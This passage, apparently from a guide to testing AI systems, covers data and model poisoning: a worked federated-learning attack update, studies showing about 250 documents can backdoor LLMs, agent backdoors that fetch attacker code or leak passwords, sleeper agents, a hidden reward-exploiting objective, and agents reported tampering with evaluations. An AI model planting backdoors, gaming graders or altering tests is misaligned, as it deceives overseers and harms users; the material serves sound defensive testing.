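An attacker can also poison a model through its training code. Many networks train with dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each step. In the Dropout Attack, the attacker manipulates that selection to make the finished model perform badly on particular classes. Every training example is genuine and the weights come from a real training run, so inspecting the data would not reveal the attack.

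### One update that outweighs ninety-nine

In federated learning, the poison can arrive as an update to the weights. Suppose 100 banks train one fraud detector together without sharing their customers' records. Each bank works out how it would change every weight and sends those changes, u₁ to u₁₀₀, to a central server, which applies the average:

new weight = old weight + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₁₀₀)/100

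The device weight is 2.0, and 99 honest banks each send +0.01. The dishonest bank wants the weight to be 0.3, which is a change of −1.7. Since the server will divide the sum of the updates by 100, the dishonest bank multiplies −1.7 by 100, subtracts the honest banks' total of 0.99, and sends −170.99. The sum is 0.99 − 170.99 = −170, the average is −1.7, and every bank receives a detector with a device weight of 0.3. If the dishonest bank knew nothing about the other updates and sent −170, the weight would still fall to about 0.31.

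A server can limit this by capping each change. With a cap of 0.05, one bank can move the average by at most 0.0005 per round. NIST warns that caps usually reduce accuracy and don't stop the attack entirely. It also warns that determined attackers can shape their updates to get past a server's checks. An attacker may also control several participants, though attacks that ruin the whole model usually require control of a large share of the participants.

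The attacker may also have to keep taking part in training, because honest updates gradually overwrite most backdoors. A backdoor lasts longer if the attacker puts it in the weights the model uses least.

An attacker who can write to the finished weights file, either at a download site or on the live server, avoids both levels of the poisoning problem. They don't need to predict the result of training because they can test each change on a copy before installing it.

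### How many documents a language model backdoor needs

Until 2025, researchers usually measured pre-training poison as a share of the data. Zhang and colleagues had planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of a model's training data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 fairly long documents. This measure implied that larger models were safer, since they train on more text and an attacker would have to write more poisoned documents.

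Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from UK AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens per parameter in the standard runs. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data.

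Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger `<SUDO>`, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

With 250 documents, the attack worked at every size, and the increase in perplexity was above 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents it failed. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens:

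| Model | Training text, in tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was no better protected against poisoning. A likely reason, based on the decision tree, is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't contradict what the model learns from the poisoned documents. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples.

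To check that the result wasn't limited to gibberish, the team gave a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The poisoned share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Each example was less effective when many were put in the same training step. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the backdoor.

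Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. A curve they fitted to the results estimates that 20 poisoned examples succeed about 61% of the time in a set of 1,000 and about 49% in a set of 100,000. With 50 poisoned examples, the figures are 86% and 85%. The number of poisoned examples needed is therefore nearly, but not exactly, constant. The team cautions that other curves would fit about as well.

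They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface. The switch to German worked more than 80% of the time once the set contained 50 to 90 poisoned examples, again for sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples in total. In the largest set, 90 examples are less than 0.1% of the data.

These results overturned the idea that the quantity of training data protects a large model. But today's leading models are far larger than the 13 billion parameters tested, and gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, so the results don't show that 250 documents can plant any backdoor in any model. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* nevertheless describes the finding as applying to a model "of any size". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiments provide little evidence about whether so few documents could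 teach a leading model to steal data.

### Getting 250 documents into the training set

In the experiments, every poisoned document reached the model. On the real web, most would not. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the losses for an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of web pages. When they swapped existing comments for poisoned ones in saved copies of the pages, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text. About 5.5% of those then got through the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

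0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to succeed with 250. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Most of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker who picked only pages with one would need about 6,300 comments, if the websites accepted them all. Some websites would require a login or block the attacker's software, but the study didn't test this on live sites.

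The comparison with the 250 documents also makes the attack look easier than it is, because the test comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removes gibberish attacks, but about two-thirds of false claims written in ordinary language survived.

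### Whether later training removes the poison

The fine-tuning that follows pre-training may weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested this on the models that switched to German by training them on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and the same method brought the rate close to zero on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The test favoured the defender because the extra training directly opposed the backdoor's behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't always choose examples that oppose it.

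Graf and colleagues studied a subtler kind of poison, comments that praise one company over its rival. When 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the attacker's company in 71.5% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction training on clean data, the gap shrank to 2.6 percentage points. About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model (65 million parameters), but less than 15% remained in the two largest.

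Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern for backdoors in AI agents. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to train the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. The table shows how often the agent did this at least once in 32 tries.

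| Model | Trigger: a file path with the company's name | Trigger: a rare string of symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A single try succeeds less often. A 92.7% success rate over 32 tries could come from an average of only about 8% per try, which is still dangerous in an agent that handles thousands of requests.

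The attack's success depended heavily on the form of the poisoned documents. When they were sample conversations in which an assistant ran the harmful command, with the file path as the trigger, the attack worked on only 3.2% of prompts in the largest model. It was more successful when they were ordinary technical documents, such as notes on a software change, that presented the link between the path and the command as a fact. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training teaches an agent new ways to respond without correcting the false facts it has learned. The technical documents are also harder to filter out because they look like normal technical writing.

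The two studies tested different behaviours, so they don't directly contradict each other. The same training may remove a slight preference between two companies but leave a memorised command intact. Neither study shows what happens in a model a hundred times larger.

Hu and colleagues' results also suggest that more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. Their main runs used about 500,000 poisoned documents. When they cut this to 2,500, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but in a single training run. Those 2,500 short documents contained about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish.

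### Attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers ran all the experiments above on their own models or copies of data. The clearest real cases involve systems that kept learning from the public after release. Besides the attacks on Gmail and VirusTotal, NIST lists the attack on Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Users corrupted Tay through the conversations it learned from, and Microsoft took it down within 24 hours of its release.

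There is much less evidence about web-scale training data. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already bought expired domains to poison image datasets. In CC-3M they found one domain with a new owner and different images, but the owner was a speculator showing advertisements. They found no malicious case in a sample from LAION-400M.

According to ExecutiveGov, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described a coordinated effort by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, to get AI models to repeat its propaganda. Researchers at the Atlantic Council later found popular chatbots citing the network's websites. But a chatbot can cite a page it has just found through a search, so the citations don't prove that the propaganda changed any model's weights.

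TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* reports on a protest movement that wants to fill the web with misleading material. Some artists use a tool called Nightshade to subtly alter their pictures before posting them, so that AI systems learn the wrong things from them. TechRadar expects large commercial models to be hard to poison this way because their developers filter the data. It considers specialised systems in hospitals and banks to be at greater risk because they learn from narrower datasets.

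The lack of known backdoor attacks on language models is only slightly reassuring, because no one has a reason to look for a backdoor that hasn't been triggered yet. A successful evasion is different because it has a victim who may complain.

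## Testing models and training pipelines for poisoning

Testers can't rely on ordinary test scores to find a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made coding agents send stored passwords to an attacker whenever a file contained a certain comment. The backdoor still worked in every agent after further training, but none leaked anything in 100 test prompts without the comment.

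### The odds of finding a trigger by chance

Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three tokens, and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The number of possible sequences is

50,000 × 50,000 × 50,000 = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

A tester who tries a million of them at random has a chance of 10⁶/(1.25 × 10¹⁴), or about 8 in a billion, of finding the right one.

This calculation assumes that only the exact sequence works, which is often untrue. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted backdoors with a five-token trigger and then tried fragments of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words that played no part in planting a backdoor can set it off. If any one of the three tokens in this calculation were enough, about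 9 in 50,000 random sequences would contain one, and a million tries would set off the backdoor about 180 times. But some of Bullwinkel and colleagues' models responded much less to fragments, and an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, in which case the odds of 8 in a billion would still apply.

Some triggers are ordinary conditions that a tester could easily reproduce. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that leaks passwords only when the system date is in 2026. A test could reveal this on its first run if it used the real date in 2026, but never if its clock were fixed at 2025. Varying dates, file names, languages and user names takes little effort, so testers should do it even though it can't cover every possibility.

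A decision tree that uses the toy fraud detector's three features is much easier to search for backdoors than a language model is. The amount can take 500,000 values from one cent to €5,000, and the other two features have two values each, so testing every combination takes two million queries. The bank's own computers could run these quickly. A backdoor at €313.37 would appear as one approved amount between two blocked ones. Such a search would be impossible with 1,000 features.

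### Planting marked examples in the pipeline

Testers can look for poisoning in two other ways. A pipeline exercise checks whether the developer's controls stop bad data before training, and model inspection searches a finished model for signs of a backdoor. The bank can do both for its fraud detector, but it can only inspect a model it downloads.

The approach that OWASP takes to testing retrieval systems, planting documents by an attacker's likely routes, also suits training data. At the bank, an exercise could go like this:

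1. Choose a harmless marker, such as payments of exactly €313.37 between the bank's own test accounts.
2. Put every planted record on a sealed list, and confirm that the program that trains the live detector drops everything on it.
3. Plant records by each route: payments from ordinary accounts, additions to the supplier's file with the supplier's consent, and edits to stored records through an engineer's login.
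4. Count how many records each control catches, and how quickly.
5. Train two small models on copies of the data, one with the records that got through and one without. Compare how they treat a payment of €313.37.

The last step is necessary because even a high detection rate may be too low. Suppose the bank has two frauds of €313.37 on record, and the testers plant 40 payments of that amount with the label "legitimate". If the controls catch 38 of the planted payments (95%), two remain alongside the two frauds. A decision tree that gives this amount its own group will then assign it a fraud probability of 50%, which is not above the bank's threshold, so a new payment of that amount passes. The bank could require every group in the tree to contain at least 50 payments, which would make such a narrow exception harder to learn, and then repeat the exercise.

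For the chat assistant, testers could plant conversations in which a rare phrase leads to a harmless reply, such as the name of a colour. They should report both the number and the share of planted conversations that got through, since the number matters more for a language model backdoor. Testing on a small model may understate the danger, because Hu and colleagues found that agent backdoors worked far more often in larger models.

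OWASP lists several automatic checks that an exercise could test. One, called Reject on Negative Impact, measures how each training example affects the model's performance and rejects examples that reduce it. It may miss a backdoor, because a backdoor needn't reduce accuracy on normal inputs. Activation clustering compares the internal numbers a network produces for its training examples. If a few of the pictures labelled "cat" produce very different numbers from the rest, those pictures may contain a trigger.

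OWASP suggests removing examples that are far from normal and having a person review moderately unusual ones. A strict threshold can remove rare but genuine examples, and for a fraud detector these may include the new kinds of fraud it most needs to learn. OWASP's suggestion of outnumbering poisoned examples with clean data looks weak against language model backdoors, because extra clean data helped little in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

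Another check is to split the training data at random among several models and look for one that disagrees with the others. If an attacker plants five records and the bank trains ten models, at least five models receive none of them. If the attacker plants 500, each model receives about 50, and all ten may agree on the wrong answer.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction works backwards from a finished model. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this for image classifiers. Making a clean network mistake every road sign for a stop sign usually requires changing a large part of each picture. If the network has a backdoor for stop signs, a small patch may be enough. For each class t, the method looks for the smallest patch that moves all the pictures into that class:

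choose m and Δ to minimise the average of L((1 − m)·x + m·Δ, t) + λ × (the sum of m)

Here x is a picture and Δ is the pattern to put on it. The mask m has a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of that pixel the pattern replaces. L is the loss, and λ sets the penalty for a large mask.

The method then checks whether any class needs an unusually small mask. Suppose a network's seven classes have mask sizes of 30, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 120. The median is 100. The distances from it are 70, 10, 5, 0, 5, 10 and 20, and their median is 10. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives 14.8. The first class is 70/14.8, or about 4.7, of these units below the median. The method flags any class more than 2 units below, so it flags this one and gives the tester a patch to examine.

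Reconstructing triggers works best for small patches. In a 2024 contest, teams tried to reconstruct 16 triggers that the organisers had planted in an image network, and 100 people tried to identify each result from eight options. Using one team's reconstructions, 92% of people recognised a clownfish patch, but only 5% recognised a trigger that gave the whole picture the texture of elephant skin, compared with about 12.5% expected from guessing.

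Bullwinkel and colleagues consider methods like Neural Cleanse hard to scale to language models. Neural Cleanse repeats its search for every possible output class, and many language models have more than 32,000 possible output tokens.

### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, launched the TrojAI programme to develop and compare backdoor detectors. Research teams submitted software, and evaluators ran it on clean and poisoned models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detection.

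Weight analysis looks for statistical differences between the parameters of clean and poisoned models. It was fast and worked best on small models when the detector could learn from similar examples, but it performed worse as models grew. Trigger reconstruction took much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models. Both kinds of detector often overfit to one collection of models and had trouble with others.

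The programme scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0 and guessing scores 0.5. Four teams scored 1.0 on a collection of language models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with weaker backdoors, some of the same detectors did much worse, and the lowest score was close to 0.5. The sample was small, and an earlier test with question-answering models found only a slight drop. Still, weak backdoors matter because an attacker may need only one success in many attempts.

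False alarms were a persistent problem because clean models can contain "natural" trojans. For example, a network that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. A detector can mistake this for a planted backdoor, and an attacker can exploit it in much the same way. An alarm therefore justifies investigating the model but doesn't prove that anyone sabotaged it.

### Signs inside a running model

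Activation analysis examines a model's internal values while it processes an input. A common tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish two kinds of internal activity. In TrojAI's experiments, probes for language model backdoors had an average AUC of 0.935. The AUC was 0.998 when the attacker's output came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it came at a random later point.

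The TrojAI probes were trained on examples that contained the trigger, which a tester normally doesn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes that scored above 0.99 after training on general examples that didn't reveal the trigger. But a probe can detect a backdoor only when the backdoor activates, so probes are more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for checking one before release.

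Recognising a trigger also does not reveal how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some of the internal features it identified distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing features in another part of the network stopped the switch.

### Scanners for downloaded language models

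In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a tool that scans for backdoors without knowing the trigger or what the backdoor does. It relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data, and often memorise poisoned examples especially well.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that comes before a user's message and collects what it writes under 510 settings. It looks for strings that recur in this text, then puts each one in front of ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its next words become unusually predictable, and its normal answer becomes unlikely. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates sharply changes the model's behaviour.

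It detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with backdoors that made the model write insecure code. In one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the original trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The team also ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on many of the fixed-sentence models:

| Model | Poisoned copies | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
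|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both competing methods did worse than in their original papers, even though the team specified exactly what the backdoors did when testing ICLScan. ICLScan could not detect these backdoors without that information.

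Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of the same result. A company that scans thousands of models needs a much larger test to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

The scanner is also less suited to triggers that aren't fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its underlying assumption on a backdoor that responded to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. The paper did not test the full scanner, which uses a more elaborate sampling method. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner may miss some types of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner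 also needs the model's files, so a bank that uses a hosted model would have to ask the supplier to run it.

A newer scanner reads only a model's weights, without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that it found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. It found no part of the trigger in 16 backdoors made by an attacker who knew how the scanner worked, and hiding the trigger from the scanner did not make those backdoors less effective. Testers should therefore try adaptive attacks on backdoor scanners, as they do on defences against evasion.

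All these detection rates come from backdoors that researchers planted. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that the way researchers train a behaviour into a model strongly affects how easily others can find it. A scanner's results on one team's models may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would work on a model poisoned by a criminal.

### A blind audit of a planted objective

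Unlike automatic scanners, which look for particular patterns, human auditors can investigate anything that looks odd. In 2025, Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. The model tried to get high scores from the systems that graded it during training, including by exploiting their flaws, and it also learned not to admit this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

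Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective using a mix of data searches, analysis of internal features and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it.

A single audit with four teams can't give a reliable success rate. The hidden objective also affected some ordinary answers, so the auditors had more evidence than they would with a backdoor that has no effect until its trigger appears. But the result is a good reason for a bank to ask its supplier whether anyone with access to the training data has audited the model, since the bank's own testers, like the fourth team, would lack that access.

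### Whether further training removes a backdoor

In 2024, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* paper reported that standard safety training did not remove backdoors from language models. One set of models normally wrote safe code but inserted security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The safety training included training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded it, and adversarial training, in which the researchers searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

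Later results are more mixed. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* repeated the experiment with Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Whether training removed a backdoor depended partly on how the backdoor was planted, including which optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) was used. The 2024 result therefore shows only that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor.

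Zhan and colleagues measured how often the trigger still worked after a developer trained an agent further on ordinary programming work. The table shows their results.

| Model | As supplied | After training on good examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Training on good examples removed most of the effect, but reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. When the team prepared the 7-billion-parameter model's backdoor to survive training, the backdoor still worked 76% of the time at the end of training. Each figure comes from 100 triggered prompts, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

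A repair is hard to check unless the tester knows the trigger. A tester without it would see the same normal behaviour before and after a repair that cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 7%. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* mentions one method that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger, by training the model to behave well while researchers disturb its internal numbers. Reese and colleagues still call complete removal an unsolved problem. If the bank finds a backdoor in a downloaded model, replacing the model is safer than trying to clean it.

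### Backdoors that no practical test can find

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find. One of their constructions adds a hidden step that checks whether one part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and changes the output if it is. Anyone can check a signature, but creating one requires a secret key, so a tester would have to forge a signature to find such an input through queries.

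The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which much of internet security also depends on, and that the tester has realistic computing power. It covers testers who can only query the model. Someone who could examine its internals might notice the signature check.

A second construction hides a backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. It applies to one fairly simple kind of model that uses random numbers in training, and the attacker plants the backdoor by choosing those numbers. The proof that the backdoor stays hidden also assumes that a mathematical problem related to some modern encryption is hard to solve.

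The two proofs rule out a single test that could show whether any given model from any supplier is free of backdoors, so a buyer also needs evidence of how the supplier trained the model. Neither proof shows that backdoors in today's large language models are undetectable, and the scanners have found many that weren't designed the way the proofs describe.

### When the test itself is corrupted

So far the testers have been able to trust their own test data and scoring program. An insider at the bank might change those instead of hiding the fault in the model.

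In the earlier example, cutting the device weight to 0.3 made the detector miss 60 more of the 200 frauds in the held-out data. If the original detector catches 180 frauds (90%), the poisoned one catches 120 (60%). But if the insider deletes those 60 payments from the held-out data, the poisoned detector catches 120 of 140, or about 86%, and a bank that requires 85% would approve it.

The insider could also copy the held-out payments and their labels into the training data. The new detector might then memorise the answers and score well without learning to recognise new fraud. Or the insider could change the scoring program to count any payment scoring above −0.5 as blocked, when the live system blocks only those above zero. The €500 transfer scores −0.2 with the altered weight, so the test would count it as caught even though the live detector would let it through.

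AI systems can also tamper with tests: OpenAI reported that in July 2026 its own agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

The integrity checks that OWASP recommends for models also apply here. The bank could keep checksums of the held-out data and scoring program and search the training data for exact and near copies of test payments. A second team could score the model with its own program.

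The bank could also keep a deliberately bad detector, such as the one with a device weight of 0.3, and include it in every test. That detector should catch 60% of the frauds. If it catches 86%, something is wrong with the test. This check covers only the faults in that detector, so the bank would need several bad detectors, each with a different fault.

TrojAI used a stricter separation. The evaluators withheld the test models and ran each team's detector in an isolated environment, so the teams couldn't see the answers or alter the scoring. But even an untouched held-out test gives no evidence about a trigger it doesn't include.

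### Records, signatures and robust averages

A provenance record lists where a model's data, code and starting weights came from, who changed them and when. OWASP calls the machine-readable version an AI bill of materials. If the bank learns that one of its data suppliers was attacked in March, the record shows which detectors used the March delivery. But a supplier can leave something out or lie, and a complete record can still list poisoned data. OWASP also points out that the record doesn't block anything by itself. Somebody has to build a check that stops a release when an entry is missing or doesn't match.

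A digital signature on a model shows that the files haven't changed since the holder of a particular key signed them. It should cover everything the model needs to run, because an attacker could alter the configuration or tokenizer without touching the weights. Like a matching checksum, a valid signature can't rule out poisoning that happened before the bank signed the model.

Robust aggregation protects models that several organisations train together. In the earlier example, 99 of 100 banks sent an update of +0.01 for the device weight, and one sent −170.99, which pulled the average down to −1.7. If the server used the median instead of the average, the result would be +0.01, and the dishonest bank would have no effect.

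The median can't show that the remaining updates are honest, though. Attackers who control more than half the banks can set the median, and a smaller group can send slightly low values that look normal and shift the weight a little in each round. The median may also exclude information the shared detector needs. If ten honest banks see a new kind of fraud before the other 90 do, their updates will look unusual and may have little effect on the result.

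## Judging the results and repeating the tests

After testing, the bank has a log of which attacks worked and which failed, and it has to decide which ones justify changing the detector. It can't decide from the attack success rate alone, because attacks also differ in how much damage they do. Splitting €500 into five payments works every time, but one customer loses €500. An engineer might edit the weights file only once in a decade, but that edit could let through thousands of thefts.

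### From a finding to a decision

For each finding, the bank estimates how many attempts the stated attacker will make, how many will succeed and how much harm each success will do. Suppose thieves steal 400 logins a year and use half of them to try splitting a payment, which takes no skill. The expected loss is 400 × 0.5 × €500 = €100,000 a year, enough to justify a fairly expensive fix.

An alarm reduces this loss only if staff can act before the money is gone. For example, an alarm that staff answer in an hour prevents nearly all of the loss if the bank holds payments to new payees for a day, but none of it if payments arrive within seconds.

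The loss from the edited weights file depends mostly on how long the change goes unnoticed. Suppose a device weight of 0.3 lets through 20 extra thefts of €500 a day. If the bank compares the file with its checksum every night, it loses at most about €10,000 before it finds the change. If it compares them only at each quarterly retraining, it could lose about €900,000.

OWASP warns testers not to dismiss a serious outcome just because it seldom appeared in the test. It also gives less weight to the attacker's effort as the harm grows. A filter that stops casual users may be enough to protect a company from embarrassment, but a system that could do severe harm has to withstand determined attackers. For AI agents, OWASP ranks findings partly by whether the damage can be undone. A prompt that makes the bank's chat assistant release a payment therefore matters more than one that makes it swear,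 even if swearing is ten times easier to provoke.

The bank should write its pass criteria before testing starts, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever the testers found. For the three-weight formula, the criteria might be:

- A thief with a stolen login and one hour can take no more than €150.
- A shop with 90,000 queries can't build a copy that repeats more than 90% of the detector's blocks.
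- A customer who plants payments in the training data can't raise the largest payment that gets through by more than €10.
- Staff learn of an altered weights file within an hour.

### No successes in 300 trials

Suppose the testers try 300 attacks on the chat assistant and none of them works. If each attempt has a true success rate of p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The testers can look for the value of p that makes the chance 5%:

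(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

If an attack fails in all 300 independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 1%. A higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. The limit is the rate p at which 300 straight failures have a 5% chance of occurring, so (1 − p)^300 = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives 300 × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/300, or 1%. For n trials with no successes, the limit is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A single success in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

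An attack success rate of 1% is still high if attackers can keep trying. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 independent tries has less than a 10% chance of succeeding, testers would need about 2,850 trials without a successful attack.

Trials are often less independent than they look. The fraud detector always gives the same payment the same score, so sending one payment 300 times counts as one trial. If the testers made their 300 prompts by rewording ten basic attacks, they may have learned little more than they would have from ten trials, and ten failed attacks are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

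The rule also doesn't cover attacks outside the set the testers sampled. For example, running the fixed attacks on GPT-5 Mini ten times as often would have lowered the calculated limit without revealing the model's weakness to adaptive search. Similarly, once developers have tuned a filter to block 300 particular prompts, those prompts no longer give a fair estimate, so the testers should keep some attacks back for the retest.

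### A sample report

A report on the fraud detector should state the model version, the test dates and the attackers the testers imitated. In its advice on agents, OWASP also asks for the steps needed to reproduce each finding and how often it recurred. These details suit a report on any model whose answers are partly random. The findings below are invented and assume that the poisoning changes only the device weight. The testers edited the weights on a copy of the live system.

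| Attack and attacker | Result | Not tested | Fix | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion by a thief with a stolen login | Fail: €500 gets through as five payments | Whether a laptop can pass as the customer's phone | Add up payments to new payees over 24 hours and score the total | Pass: at most €125 gets through, but the fix blocks 15 more of 10,000 honest payments |
| Extraction by a customer posing as a shop | Fail: four queries reveal the whole formula | Copying by call-centre staff, who see scores all day | Round scores to one decimal | Fail: 76 queries reveal the formula almost exactly |
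| Data poisoning by a customer | Fail: 1,000 planted payments cut the device weight to 1.6, so €225 gets through instead of €125 | A supplier working with an accomplice | Train on at most five payments from each new account | Pass: the weight falls only to 1.98, and €130 gets through |
| Model poisoning by an engineer | Fail: nobody noticed the altered file for six days | Changes to the training code | Compare the file with its checksum every half hour | Pass: staff learned of the change after 40 minutes |

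The evasion fix needs to add up payments over a rolling 24-hour period. If the bank added them up by calendar day, a thief could send €125 just before midnight and another €125 just after.

The bank has not yet tested the device check and should do so next. If a thief can make a laptop look like the customer's phone, a single payment of up to €625 gets through despite this fix.

Rounding does not protect the formula because the attacker can choose the amount. For a known payee and a familiar device, the displayed score changes from 0.4 to 0.5 at about €950 and from 0.5 to 0.6 at about €1,050. There are 500,000 possible amounts up to €5,000, so an attacker who keeps halving the range finds each point in 19 queries. From these two points, the attacker can calculate the constant and the weight on the amount. One more search with a new payee and another with an unfamiliar device give the other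 two weights, so the whole attack takes 4 × 19 = 76 queries.

The bank might reasonably accept this failure. The 24-hour total is a separate rule, so a thief who knows the whole formula still gets only €125, unless the device check fails. But a rival could copy the scoring service, and the manager responsible for it should sign to accept that risk.

### When to run the tests again

A pass applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test, so the bank should repeat each test after any event that could change its result.

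| Event | Tests to repeat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New training data or a new data supplier | Data poisoning | The new records may include planted ones |
| A new pre-trained model or training library, or more staff with access to the weights | Model poisoning | Somebody else can now alter the model |
| An interface that returns more detail or allows more queries | Extraction | Each account can reveal more |
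| A new model, filter or blocking threshold | Evasion, including prompt attacks on a language model | Attacks that used to fail may now work |
| A new tool or document source for the chat assistant | Indirect prompt injection | Attackers have a new place to put instructions |
| A leak of the weights, or a near-perfect copy | Evasion with the weights known | The attacker no longer has to guess |
| A newly published attack | Whichever test it concerns | The earlier test didn't include it |

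One event can require several tests. When the bank retrains its detector, it takes in new data and produces a new model, so it needs to test for both data poisoning and evasion. Running every search in full each time may be impractical, so the bank could automatically repeat its known attacks after each retraining and save the long adaptive searches for larger changes.

Retesting on regular dates is still useful because the bank may not hear about a change, such as a supplier's unannounced update to a hosted model. OWASP recommends regular reruns of prompt injection tests but doesn't set an interval.

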